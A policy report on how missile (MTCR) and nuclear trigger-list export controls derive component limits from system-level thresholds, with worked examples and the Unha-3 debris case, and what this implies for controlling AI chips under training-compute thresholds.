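# Deriving component controls from a system-level capability threshold: missile and nuclear export lists, and what they imply for AI hardware

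## Background: control lists, linking phrases and what AI training needs

A control list is a published list of goods that a company may export only with a government licence, or not at all. Governments use such lists to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from buyers they do not trust. Many entries are dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. The European Union's *List of Dual-Use Items* ranges from nuclear materials through electronics, computers and lasers to aerospace and propulsion, and writes into law the controls that several groups of supplier states have agreed. One such group is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal body whose members share a control list called the Annex. The EU's November 2025 revision is still based on the March 2024 Annex, according to the *Summary of amendments to Annex 1 in November 2025* (2025).

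The missile list starts from a complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, then works back to the parts, materials and machines needed to build it. AI governance now has a similar starting point. Several governments have passed laws that give developers extra duties once training a model has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The United States separately restricts exports of the chips that perform those operations. Limits for chips, their memory and the links between them might be derived from a limit on training, as limits for engines are derived from a limit on rockets. Whether this is possible depends partly on how list-makers tie a part to a system and partly on what training requires.

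### Why lists name parts

Banning only the sale of complete rockets would stop few determined buyers. A government that cannot buy a rocket can buy an engine from one supplier and a guidance set from another, and assemble them. If nobody will sell it the engine, it can try to buy the machine that shapes the motor case.

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore covers several levels of the supply chain. Item 1 covers complete rockets and drones, and Item 2 covers large subsystems, such as rocket stages and engines. Most later items cover smaller parts, propellants, composite materials, navigation instruments and test facilities. Each item has five headings: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology, which here means blueprints, know-how and training. A system that contains an item from Category I, the most sensitive category,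 also falls into Category I, unless the buyer could not separate, remove or duplicate the item. Without this rule, a seller could ship a controlled engine inside an uncontrolled vehicle.

### Three linking phrases

Pumps, bearings and memory circuits go into thousands of products, and an entry for "pumps" alone would include garden pond pumps. A component entry therefore usually has a linking phrase that ties the part to the system. The Annex uses three such phrases, each with a fixed meaning.

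"Specially designed" is the narrowest linking phrase. It describes an item whose development gave it unique properties for a predetermined purpose. Equipment counts as specially designed for a missile only if it has "no other function or use", and a machine counts as specially designed to produce one type of component only if it cannot produce other types.

"Designed or modified" requires less. The item must have properties that make it fit for a particular application, but it may have other uses. The Annex's example is a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which may also be used with corrosive fluids other than propellants.

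The phrases "usable in", "usable for", "usable as" and "capable of" require only that an item be suitable for a particular use, even if nobody configured or modified it for that use. For instance, any memory circuit built to military specification is "capable of" operating in a guidance system.

Take an imaginary pump that can feed corrosive propellant to a rocket engine. Whether an entry covers it depends on the phrase and on the pump's history:

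| The pump's history | "Specially designed" for a missile | "Designed or modified" for a missile | "Usable in" a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed for a missile, with no other use | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Developed for a missile, and also useful in chemical plants | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Developed for chemical plants, but would work in a missile | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

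Read literally, a "specially designed" entry excludes a pump with even one genuine civilian use. "Designed or modified" closes that gap, but applying it requires the manufacturer's development records. The pumps in the last two rows could be physically identical, and a customs officer could not tell from inspecting one which it was. "Usable in" requires no such records, only an engineer who can judge whether the pump would work, but it covers every chemical-plant pump that would. The nuclear trigger list has its own phrase, "especially designed or prepared", which comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

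### Measured limits and the two errors

The alternative is to define the part by numbers that anyone with the right instrument can check. The Annex's entry for radial ball bearings has no linking phrase, so the maker's intent is irrelevant. It covers bearings made to a stated international tolerance class, with an inner bore of 12 to 50 mm, an outer diameter of 25 to 100 mm and a width of 10 to 20 mm.

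In practice the drafters often mix the two methods. The real pump entry in the Annex falls under propellant control systems that are "usable in" the large rockets and drones of Item 1 and "designed or modified" to operate under strong vibration (more than 10 g rms between 20 Hz and 2 kHz). A note narrows the entry to liquid-propellant pumps with a shaft speed of at least 8,000 rpm or a discharge pressure of at least 7 MPa, about 70 times atmospheric pressure. The imaginary pump would fall outside the entry if it turned at 5,000 rpm and delivered 3 MPa, whatever it was designed for. For jet engines, the drafters used the linking phrase to widen the entry instead. One paragraph covers engines within set limits of thrust, fuel consumption, weight and diameter, and the next adds any engine designed or modified for the listed missiles, regardless of those figures.

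Any entry on a control list can cover harmless goods, which loses exporters sales and takes up officials' time, or miss useful ones, which weapons builders can then buy freely. Lowering a numerical limit misses fewer useful goods but covers more harmless ones. Linking phrases involve the same trade-off, since "usable in" tends to cover harmless goods and "specially designed" tends to miss useful ones. Drafters can sometimes write an exception for a single case. For example, the Annex covers compounds of fluorine with other halogens, oxygen or nitrogen as rocket oxidisers, but it exempts nitrogen trifluoride gas because the gas, which chipmakers use to clean their equipment, is not usable for missiles.

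Even a narrow phrase can cover too much. A US rule that took effect on 13 August 2026 removed national security controls on certain parts "specially designed" for military drones because the parts provide no significant military or intelligence capability (Federal Register, 2026). US export law has its own definition of the phrase, so the case doesn't directly test the MTCR's wording. Steptoe's *Critical updates to certain US export controls for UAVs* describes the rule as a response to the worldwide availability of drone technology that officials had treated as sensitive. An entry that was right when written can thus become too broad as the technology spreads.

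### What a derivation needs

To derive a component entry rather than choose one by judgement, the list-maker needs a model that relates the part's performance to the system's. A crude model for the pump starts from the rocket engine's thrust, which is roughly the mass of propellant burned each second multiplied by the speed of the exhaust. Suppose the smallest rocket worth controlling needs 100 kN of thrust and its exhaust leaves at 2,500 m/s. Its engine then burns 40 kg of propellant a second, and the pumps must deliver that much at a pressure above that of the combustion chamber. These two requirements set the entry's limits on flow and pressure.

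The calculation assumes that the builder uses one engine with one set of pumps. If two pumps of half the size can work side by side, the flow limit has to be halved, and if four pumps of a quarter the size can, it has to be cut by three quarters. The pressure limit is less affected, since two weak pumps in parallel do not produce a higher pressure. A derivation therefore has to identify which quantities add up across parts. This matters a great deal for AI, where the system consists of a very large number of nearly identical parts.

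### What AI training needs

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while it processes a large body of data. For a language model the data come in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Seen from the hardware it is a product of four terms:

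training compute = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

Throughput is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a training run achieves, which is always well below one because chips spend time waiting for data. Frontier AI development needs thousands of specialised chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

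The same total can be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data with the rule of thumb C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

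The two formulas should agree. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, deliver about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in 30 days at 50% utilisation. By the rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model of 70 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines under the EU's AI Act gives a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to estimating training compute. *Training compute thresholds*, a report prepared for the EU, warns that complex architectures make the estimate harder. For example, some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N must then count only the parameters used.

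Three kinds of hardware matter for a training run. The processor does the arithmetic, which is mostly matrix multiplication. Nvidia has built specialised units for this into its chips since 2017 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in one clock cycle.

Memory holds the parameters and the intermediate results. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model of 70 billion parameters needs about 1.1 terabytes before any data are loaded, which is the full memory of fourteen 80-gigabyte H100s. Memory must also be fast, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit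 arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

Interconnect, the links between chips, matters because a model spread over many chips can train only if they exchange results at every step.

Only the processor has its own term in the hardware formula. Memory and interconnect affect the result through utilisation. Once the number of chips and the time are fixed, a limit on peak throughput can be found by division. Setting a limit on memory or interconnect also requires a model of how much utilisation falls as they get slower.

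US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiply-add counts as two operations, and the speed is the theoretical peak for dense matrices, excluding the shortcuts that chips can take when many entries are zero. For the H100, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the chip runs about twice as fast, so its TPP hardly changes. Training compute, however, is counted in FLOP regardless of bit length, so a developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation can reach a given total in about half the time on chips with the same TPP. Any conversion from a training threshold to a TPP limit therefore has to assume a bit length.

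### Laws with a training-compute threshold

The EU has the lowest thresholds. Under its guidelines, a model is presumed to be general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, images or video. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) associates the final figure with models of about one billion parameters, though by the rule of thumb a model that small would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach it. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission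 gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

Three US states have set their training-compute thresholds at 10^26 operations. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Davis Wright Tremaine alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes the threshold as "integer or floating-point operations". Unlike the EU's wording, this also covers training in integer arithmetic, which could matter. California's total is cumulative and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*,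 so several modest runs on the same model can add up to a frontier model. In Congress, three bills on frontier AI were still pending in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses 10^26, but as one of three conditions. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the model must also apply cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. Neither of these is quantitative, so no chip specification could be derived from them.

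The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) suggests that a fixed threshold is likely to miss some capable models, because more efficient training can bring them below it. Article 51 of the AI Act (text on ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when improvements in algorithms or hardware make this necessary. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that dozens of models were about to pass the 10^25 threshold and that the Commission had not yet committed to an update. The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Any chip limit derived from the threshold would have to change with it.

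## The missile regime: motors, guidance sets and production machines

In 1980 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that foreign buyers could acquire American missile technology "component by component, ostensibly for civilian purposes", under ordinary commercial licences. Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were developing rockets at the time. All five depended on parts, know-how and machinery from a few industrial countries, according to *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997). In November 1982 the Reagan administration directed its agencies to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles, and the United States negotiated the MTCR with six allies between 1983 and 1987.

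### Where 300 km and 500 kg came from

The negotiators first had to define a nuclear-capable missile. Speier (1995), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, gives a first-hand history of the talks from inside the US Defense Department. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, quotes Speier's explanation of the payload and range figures: 500 kg is the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon, and 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where a state seemed likely to use one. Bowen takes these regions to be mainly the Middle East. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, cites a Canadian government release saying that governments also considered 300 km a convenient and achievable figure on which to base export controls.

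The figures apply to a rocket's capability, regardless of its intended use. Item 1 covers ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and sounding rockets (research rockets that carry instruments to high altitude) on the same terms. Bowen reports that the United States needed about 18 months to persuade its allies that controls on missiles would not work without controls on space launchers, which use almost identical technology.

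The negotiators left out manned aircraft, although a fighter-bomber easily carries 500 kg over 300 km. A US official explained in 1987 that missiles offer more speed and surprise, and that comparable controls were not feasible in an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The system-level threshold was therefore partly a judgement about which trade governments could realistically restrict.

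The two figures have not changed since 1987, but the members have often revised the entries below them. In October 2019, for example, they changed the description of thrust vector control and the accuracy figures for guidance and navigation systems (Murphy 2019). The only change in 2024 was to a technical note on maraging steel, a high-strength alloy. The MTCR's website still listed the March 2024 Annex as current in December 2025, and NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a chronology maintained until April 2026, records no later revision.

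### How range and payload trade off

A rocket that carries 500 kg over 300 km can carry less over a longer distance or more over a shorter one. A seller could therefore describe the same rocket in several ways, some of which would put it below the threshold. To prevent this, the MTCR's Annex defines range as the maximum distance the design allows, with full tanks, on the best trajectory and in still air. Operating restrictions and the reach of data links do not change this figure. Governments must also consider the trade-off between range and payload when they review an export.

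A short calculation gives an idea of the numbers. Ignoring air resistance, a payload thrown at 45 degrees lands at a distance of v²/g, where v is its speed when the motor stops and g is the acceleration of gravity. For 300 km:

v = √(9.81 × 300,000) ≈ 1,720 m/s

The rocket equation relates this speed to the propellant burned:

v = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout)

*Complete Subsystems*, a chapter of the handbook that the US government produces for export officials, states that a solid-propellant motor needs about 450 kg of propellant to deliver a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is average thrust multiplied by burning time. It also equals the mass of propellant multiplied by the exhaust speed, so the exhaust speed must be about 2,440 m/s.

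With that exhaust speed, the rocket has to weigh about 2.02 times as much at launch as at burnout. Suppose that the motor case, nozzle and other structure weigh 15% as much as the propellant. If P is the mass of propellant in kilograms, then:

(500 + 1.15P) ÷ (500 + 0.15P) ≈ 2.02

This gives about 600 kg of propellant and a total impulse of about 1.47 million newton-seconds. Gravity and air resistance during the climb would raise the requirement, while the height and distance already covered at burnout would lower it. The result could easily be wrong by 10 or 20%.

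The same rocket would fly about 630 km with half the payload and about 120 km with twice the payload. China's M-11 missile has a nominal range of 280 km, just under the threshold, but it carries well over 500 kg and would fly further with a lighter warhead. Ozga credits the regime with delaying sales of the M-11 to Pakistan. In a Nautilus Institute paper on ballistic missile defence, analysts made a similar check on a US naval interceptor. They recalculated its range with a 500 kg payload in place of its light kill vehicle, guessing some figures that the US government had not released.

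### From the rocket to its subsystems

Item 2 covers six kinds of complete subsystem "usable in" the rockets and drones of Item 1. Like the complete systems, they belong to Category I, so governments apply a strong presumption of denial to any export. Only two of the six have a numerical limit.

| Subsystem | Numerical limit | May be treated as Category II if designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket stages | None | No exception |
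| Re-entry vehicles, with their heat shields and electronics | None | Non-weapon payloads |
| Rocket motors and engines | Total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds | Satellites (small liquid-propellant engines only) |
| Guidance sets | Accuracy of 3.33% of range or better | Manned aircraft, or missiles with a range under 300 km |
| Thrust vector control, which steers the rocket by deflecting its exhaust | None | Rockets below the Item 1 threshold |
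| Mechanisms that arm, fuze and fire a warhead | None | Systems outside Item 1 |

Not all of these entries follow from the 300 km threshold. The heat-shield entry covers shields made of ceramic or of ablative material, which carries heat away as its surface decomposes. *Complete Subsystems* says that a simple steel skin can absorb the heat of re-entry for ranges below about 1,000 km. The smallest Category I missile therefore doesn't need a listed heat shield, and the entry is relevant only to missiles with a much longer range. Controlling heat shields may still be useful, because few countries make them. The handbook names 20 countries whose companies produced rocket stages, but only eight for heat shields and heat sinks.

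### The motor figure

The motor limit of 1.1 million newton-seconds is about a quarter below the 1.47 million calculated above. The Annex and the handbook both state the limit without a derivation. Ozga notes that the members keep their negotiating records confidential because they share intelligence. Any account of how they arrived at the figure is therefore a reconstruction.

The assumption about structure cannot explain the gap. Even if the motor case weighed nothing, a single motor would need about 1.25 million newton-seconds. Applying the same simple model to the limits in the Annex gives:

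| Total impulse (newton-seconds) | Propellant | Payload over 300 km | Range with 500 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 841,000 (lower limit in Item 20) | 344 kg | 285 kg | 143 km |
| 1,100,000 (limit in Item 2) | 450 kg | 373 kg | 208 km |
| 1,470,000 (calculated requirement) | 603 kg | 500 kg | 300 km |

A missile powered by a single motor exactly at the Item 2 limit would therefore fall well short of Category I performance. The drafters may have wanted a safety margin or been thinking of rockets with several motors. According to the handbook, a missile can get its thrust from one large motor, a cluster of smaller ones, or several stages.

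Two identical motors burning side by side in a cluster each need a total impulse of about 740,000 newton-seconds to carry 500 kg over 300 km. In a two-stage rocket, each motor needs only about 690,000, because the first drops away once it is empty and leaves the second with less weight to push. Both figures are below the 1.1 million limit, and also below the lower limit in Item 20. Total impulse adds up across motors, so builders can always get under a limit by using more of them. If the drafters had lowered the limit enough to cover every possible cluster, Category I would have included the motors of ordinary artillery rockets.

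The entry for rocket stages closes part of this gap because it has no numerical limit. A complete stage built from small motors still falls under Category I if it is usable in an Item 1 rocket. To avoid Category I, a buyer must therefore buy the motors separately and build the stage. That takes engineering skill, and each extra motor adds a chance of failure. By contrast, a margin of a quarter would make almost no difference for a training cluster, where thousands of chips share the work.

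The 841,000 figure comes from a second, broader threshold. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological agents, which can weigh much less than a crude nuclear weapon. Spector reports that the MTCR's members responded by adding Item 19, which covers rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km regardless of payload. Item 20 covers the corresponding motors, from 841,000 up to 1.1 million newton-seconds. Both items are in Category II, where governments decide on exports case by case.

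A range threshold without a payload does not imply a minimum motor size, since a very small motor could carry a light enough payload 300 km. The drafters presumably had some payload in mind, and 285 kg is the one that fits the model. They may instead have been looking for a physical minimum. A 500 kg payload moving at 1,720 m/s has a momentum of 860,000 newton-seconds, and a single motor with less total impulse could not get it to that speed, however light its case. That figure is close to the impulse threshold, but this may be a coincidence.

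### How one part can put a whole system in Category I

The inclusion rule, which puts a system in Category I if it contains a Category I item, can cover systems far below the payload threshold. A research rocket that carries 100 kg of instruments falls into Category I if its motor delivers 1.2 million newton-seconds, because a buyer could remove the motor and use it in a missile.

Without exceptions, the rule would also cover the engines of many satellites. A satellite's apogee engine, which moves it into its final orbit, has little thrust but burns for a long time. At 400 newtons, an engine would reach 1.1 million newton-seconds in 46 minutes. But it would be useless for launching a missile, because the rocket in the calculation above weighs about 1.2 tonnes at launch and needs nearly 12,000 newtons to leave the ground. Total impulse is a good measure of how far a motor can send a payload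 only if the motor is strong enough to lift the rocket.

The drafters therefore added a limit on thrust. Governments may treat liquid-propellant engines for satellites as Category II if their vacuum thrust is at most 1,000 newtons, subject to end-use statements and limits on quantity. An older version, reproduced in the handbook, instead required a nozzle throat no wider than 20 mm and a chamber pressure of at most 15 bar. Thrust is roughly throat area times chamber pressure times 1.8, so the old limits allowed about 850 newtons. The current wording limits thrust directly, at nearly the same level, and leaves the engineer free to choose the throat width and chamber pressure.

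The exception for guidance sets depends instead on what the equipment was designed for. An aircraft's navigation and flight-control equipment can be far more accurate than 3.33% of the distance flown. If it counted as a Category I guidance set, the inclusion rule could put the aircraft itself in Category I, although the regime deliberately excludes manned aircraft. Item 3 similarly allows companies to export jet engines as part of a manned aircraft or in quantities suitable for spare parts.

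Large drones have made the line between aircraft and missiles harder to defend, because they can meet both Item 1 figures without being much like missiles. The United States has proposed changes to the regime since 2017. In July 2020 it began to treat some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews those of manned fighter aircraft. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends the 2020 change on the grounds that the 1980s benchmark "has not fared well" as drones have improved and found more beneficial uses. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify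 relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles.

The members can change the Annex only by consensus, but each government applies it under its own laws, so the United States could act alone. The Annex still has the 1987 figures for drones.

### Guidance sets and their instruments

A guidance set calculates the missile's position and speed, then sends corrections to the flight controls. The Annex covers sets that can achieve an accuracy of 3.33% of range or better. At a range of 300 km, this means that half the payloads land within 10 km of the target. That distance increases in proportion to range, reaching 33 km at 1,000 km.

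This is a very loose requirement. Range grows with the square of burnout speed, so a 3.33% error in range corresponds to an error of about 1.7% in speed, or 29 m/s out of 1,720. A missile would also have to be nearly two degrees off in direction to land 10 km to one side. Few working guidance sets would be less accurate than that, so the entry probably covers almost all of them.

The limits for individual instruments, in Item 9, are much tighter. The main accelerometer entry covers instruments repeatable to better than 1,250 millionths of g. Over a one-minute motor burn, an error of that size changes the measured speed by about 0.7 m/s. The main gyro entry covers instruments whose drift is stable to within half a degree per hour, or less than a hundredth of a degree per minute. Real guidance sets have other sources of error, such as vibration and poor alignment before launch, but a set built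 from instruments many times worse than the listed ones could probably still meet the 3.33% figure.

These limits are therefore much tighter than a strict derivation from the guidance set's required accuracy would give. Looser limits would have covered many cheap civilian instruments. The tighter ones leave that trade uncontrolled, but they also let a builder who can accept a miss of 10 km buy cruder instruments. A separate entry covers some of these by controlling navigation and guidance instruments built to work above 100 g.

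### Production machines and materials

A country that cannot buy a motor or a guidance set may try to make one. According to Bowen, Category II was aimed at countries that could not get complete systems, major subsystems or production facilities from abroad. It covers machines and materials with many civilian uses.

The regime restricts production facilities, which can keep making rockets, more tightly than the rockets themselves. Governments may export a Category I rocket on rare occasions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances. But the guidelines that Ozga quotes prohibit exports of production facilities for these rockets "until further notice".

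The ban on factories is nevertheless narrow, because it covers only facilities "specially designed" for Category I systems and subsystems, which excludes any machine that can also make other things. It would cover a mould made to the exact shape of one motor's propellant charge, but not a computer-controlled lathe that can turn both nozzles and pump housings. Most of the machines in a missile factory are general-purpose tools like the lathe, so the ban does not cover them.

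The drafters listed the more important general machines separately, by their measurable properties. One entry covers flow-forming machines, which press rollers against a spinning metal tube to make it longer and thinner, for example to form a motor case. A machine is listed if it can make such parts for Item 1 systems, can coordinate more than two axes at once, and either has computer control or can have it added according to the manufacturer's specification. A seller therefore cannot avoid the entry by leaving out the controller.

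Another entry covers mixers for solid propellant. A batch mixer is listed if it can work under vacuum, control its temperature and hold at least 110 litres, and has a mixing shaft mounted off centre. The 110-litre limit does not correspond to a complete motor. At the handbook's figure of about 1,600 kg per cubic metre for a solid-propellant stage, 450 kg of propellant takes up about 280 litres, so even a mixer somewhat above the limit would have to make several batches. The Annex sets no minimum capacity for continuous mixers, which produce a steady flow, and a small one can make as much propellant as a large one if it runs for longer.

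The entry for maraging steel has a clearer connection to the rocket. The case of a solid motor is a pressure vessel, and its walls must be at least this thick:

wall thickness = pressure × radius ÷ strength of the steel

The handbook describes a motor at the Item 2 limit as about 4 m long and 0.5 m in diameter. At a pressure of 7 MPa, a case made of steel at the Annex's strength limit of 1.5 GPa in its hardened state needs a wall about 1.2 mm thick and weighs about 60 kg. Steel a third as strong needs a wall three times as thick, and the case weighs about 175 kg. The extra weight would reduce the payload over 300 km from about 370 kg to 265 kg or less. These figures allow no safety margin, but they show how a material entry can be derived from the weight that stronger steel saves, which can go into payload or range.

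The entry also covers the steel only in certain forms: sheet, plate and tubing up to 5 mm thick, and tubes with walls up to 50 mm thick if their inner diameter is at least 270 mm. Thin sheet can be rolled and welded into a case. The thick tubes are presumably included because a flow-forming machine can stretch them into long, thin ones.

Governments that agreed on a list did not always enforce it, and better technical limits would have made no difference in the following cases. In January 1989, almost two years after the regime began, a Pentagon official complained of having tried for two years to get the US Commerce Department to control propellant batch mixers under the MTCR. Bowen also reports that firms in several Western European member states supplied Argentina's Condor II rocket programme, which US intelligence linked to plans for 200 missiles each for Egypt and Iraq.

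### The debris of the Unha-3

In December 2012 North Korea successfully launched its Unha-3 rocket, and South Korea salvaged debris from the sea. The debris gave investigators a rare chance to compare the parts of a working long-range rocket with a control list. By then the UN Security Council had banned the supply of listed missile items to North Korea, and Spector notes that the Council uses the MTCR Annex to define those items.

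The UN Panel of Experts (2014), which monitors the sanctions, identified 14 types of foreign part:

| Parts | Where they were made |
|---|---|
| Radial ball bearings, pressure switches, interstage connector | Former Soviet Union |
| Temperature transmitters, pressure transmitters, resistor | United Kingdom |
| Electric cable, interference filters, camera | China |
| Voltage converters | Switzerland |
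| Operational amplifiers, programmable logic chip, video decoder | United States |
| Memory chips | United States and South Korea |

The Panel found that almost all of the 14 component types were off-the-shelf products that met none of the specifications on the UN lists. The ball bearings, which came from the fuel pumps of the four rocket motors and may have been made in the 1980s, met some but not all of the four criteria in their entry. The Panel added that the interstage connector might fall under a newer version of the list. Like the pressure switches, it was taken from an old Scud missile.

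An embargo that kept out listed parts could leave the same evidence, so the debris does not prove that the list was useless. If North Korea could not import listed parts, it would have to make them itself or strip them from old missiles, and the only new foreign parts in the debris would be unlisted ones. The Panel took the purchases as a sign of the limits of North Korean industry. But the debris also shows that the embargo did not stop the rocket from flying, because North Korea filled the gaps in its own production with ordinary commercial goods.

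Buyers as well as exporters can see from the published limits what may be sold, and there is also evidence that buyers deliberately stay below them. The Panel described the Unha-3 parts as either off-the-shelf or just below the prohibited parameters. King's College London's *UN sanctions panel North Korea report shows UK companies contributed to missile programme* (2014) notes that the UN's experts on Iran had made similar findings, and that choosing goods below the limits helps buyers avoid official attention.

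Adding the Unha-3 parts to the list would not have helped much. Pressure transmitters, amplifiers and memory chips have so many uses that licensing every sale would be impractical, and they are hard to trace. The Panel could reconstruct the supply chain for only one of the 14 types, the pressure transmitters. A company in Taiwan already known for illegal exports to North Korea had acquired the five transmitters in 2006 and 2010. All manufacturers the Panel contacted said they had not sold such items to North Korean entities.

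Missile parts other than small electronics can also fall outside the control lists. In May 2013 a country that the Panel did not name inspected an air shipment of supposed spare parts for fishing vessels. The Panel concluded that every item was for Scud missiles and that the cargo came from North Korea. None of the items met the criteria on the lists of prohibited nuclear, missile and other weapons-related goods. The Panel could call the shipment illegal only because UN resolutions also banned North Korea from exporting arms and related materiel.

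Governments can restrict some unlisted goods through catch-all controls, which require a licence for any item once the authorities have told the exporter that it may be meant for such a missile. These controls depend on knowing who the buyer is. The 2013 UN resolution contained a catch-all provision against North Korea, but a year later the Panel knew of no case in which a government had used it to stop a transfer.

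Machine tools were harder for North Korea to do without. The Panel found that the country's precision manufacturing still depended on obtaining computer-controlled machine tools and their components from abroad. In 2013 the United States indicted the Taiwanese trader Alex Tsai and his son over a machine tool that could be used to produce weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors alleged that the tool had gone from the United States to Taiwan, and the Panel thought it highly likely that its final destination was North Korea. A Taiwanese court had already convicted Tsai in 2008 of forging invoices and shipping restricted materials to North Korea.

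## The nuclear trigger list: gas centrifuge parts

Nuclear suppliers had to start from a phrase in a treaty, whereas the founders of the missile regime chose their own threshold. Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, members may sell certain goods to countries without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The article covers nuclear material itself, as well as equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

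The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". A reactor vessel clearly fits the description, but a reactor also needs pumps, valves, cables and concrete. A government that wanted to help its exporters could argue that these were ordinary industrial goods.

### From a phrase to a list

Between 1971 and 1974, 15 states that sold nuclear goods, or might soon do so, held informal meetings in Vienna, chaired by a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they wanted a shared definition of the phrase and shared export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Without these, a supplier could win orders by reading the treaty more loosely than its rivals.

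In 1972 the members agreed on two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment, and the IAEA circulated them in September 1974. An annex defines the equipment in detail. The result became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers safeguards. The seller's government must ensure that safeguards cover any special fissionable material the buyer produces, processes or uses in the plant that receives the item. The list therefore sets conditions for a sale, whereas the missile regime has a strong presumption that governments will refuse to export Category I items.

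The Committee's decisions have no legal force of their own. Members make them by consensus, and each applies them through its own export laws. The formal conditions concern sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, and few countries are still outside it. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counted only Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan.

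The list has a wider effect through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a second body of exporting states, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. In 1977 the Zangger Committee aligned its annex with that group's guidelines. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected to one addition, heavy-water plants, according to a history reprinted in MCIS CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010). Heavy water slows neutrons in some reactors, which can then run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, but the plants that make it handle no special fissionable material. The three governments argued that Article III.2 did not cover these plants and that listing them would in effect change the treaty. They still agreed to control exports of the plants under their commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

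Their objection was about how far back along the supply chain the treaty's phrase could reach. The Suppliers Group did not have this problem, because its guidelines do not depend on the wording of Article III.2. In 2007 the Zangger Committee agreed on procedures for harmonising the two lists, and the *Briefing Book* described the annexes as identical by 2010. The Suppliers Group keeps a separate list of dual-use items, and its entry for high-strength aluminium became important in the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

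### Drawing a boundary around the plant

The drafters did not begin with a performance figure comparable to 500 kg over 300 km. They described what each type of plant does and drew a boundary around the equipment that does it. The current text, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), places three groups of equipment inside the boundary of a reactor:

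- items inside the reactor vessel or attached directly to it
- equipment that controls the level of power in the core
- components that normally contain, touch or control the primary coolant, the fluid that carries heat away from the core

Anyone who exports the whole set of major items inside this boundary must meet the conditions. Ten other entries cover individual items, such as vessels, control rods and coolant pumps, when companies sell them separately. Governments also reserve the right to control anything else inside the boundary, so they can still control an item missing from the ten entries if an official notices the sale.

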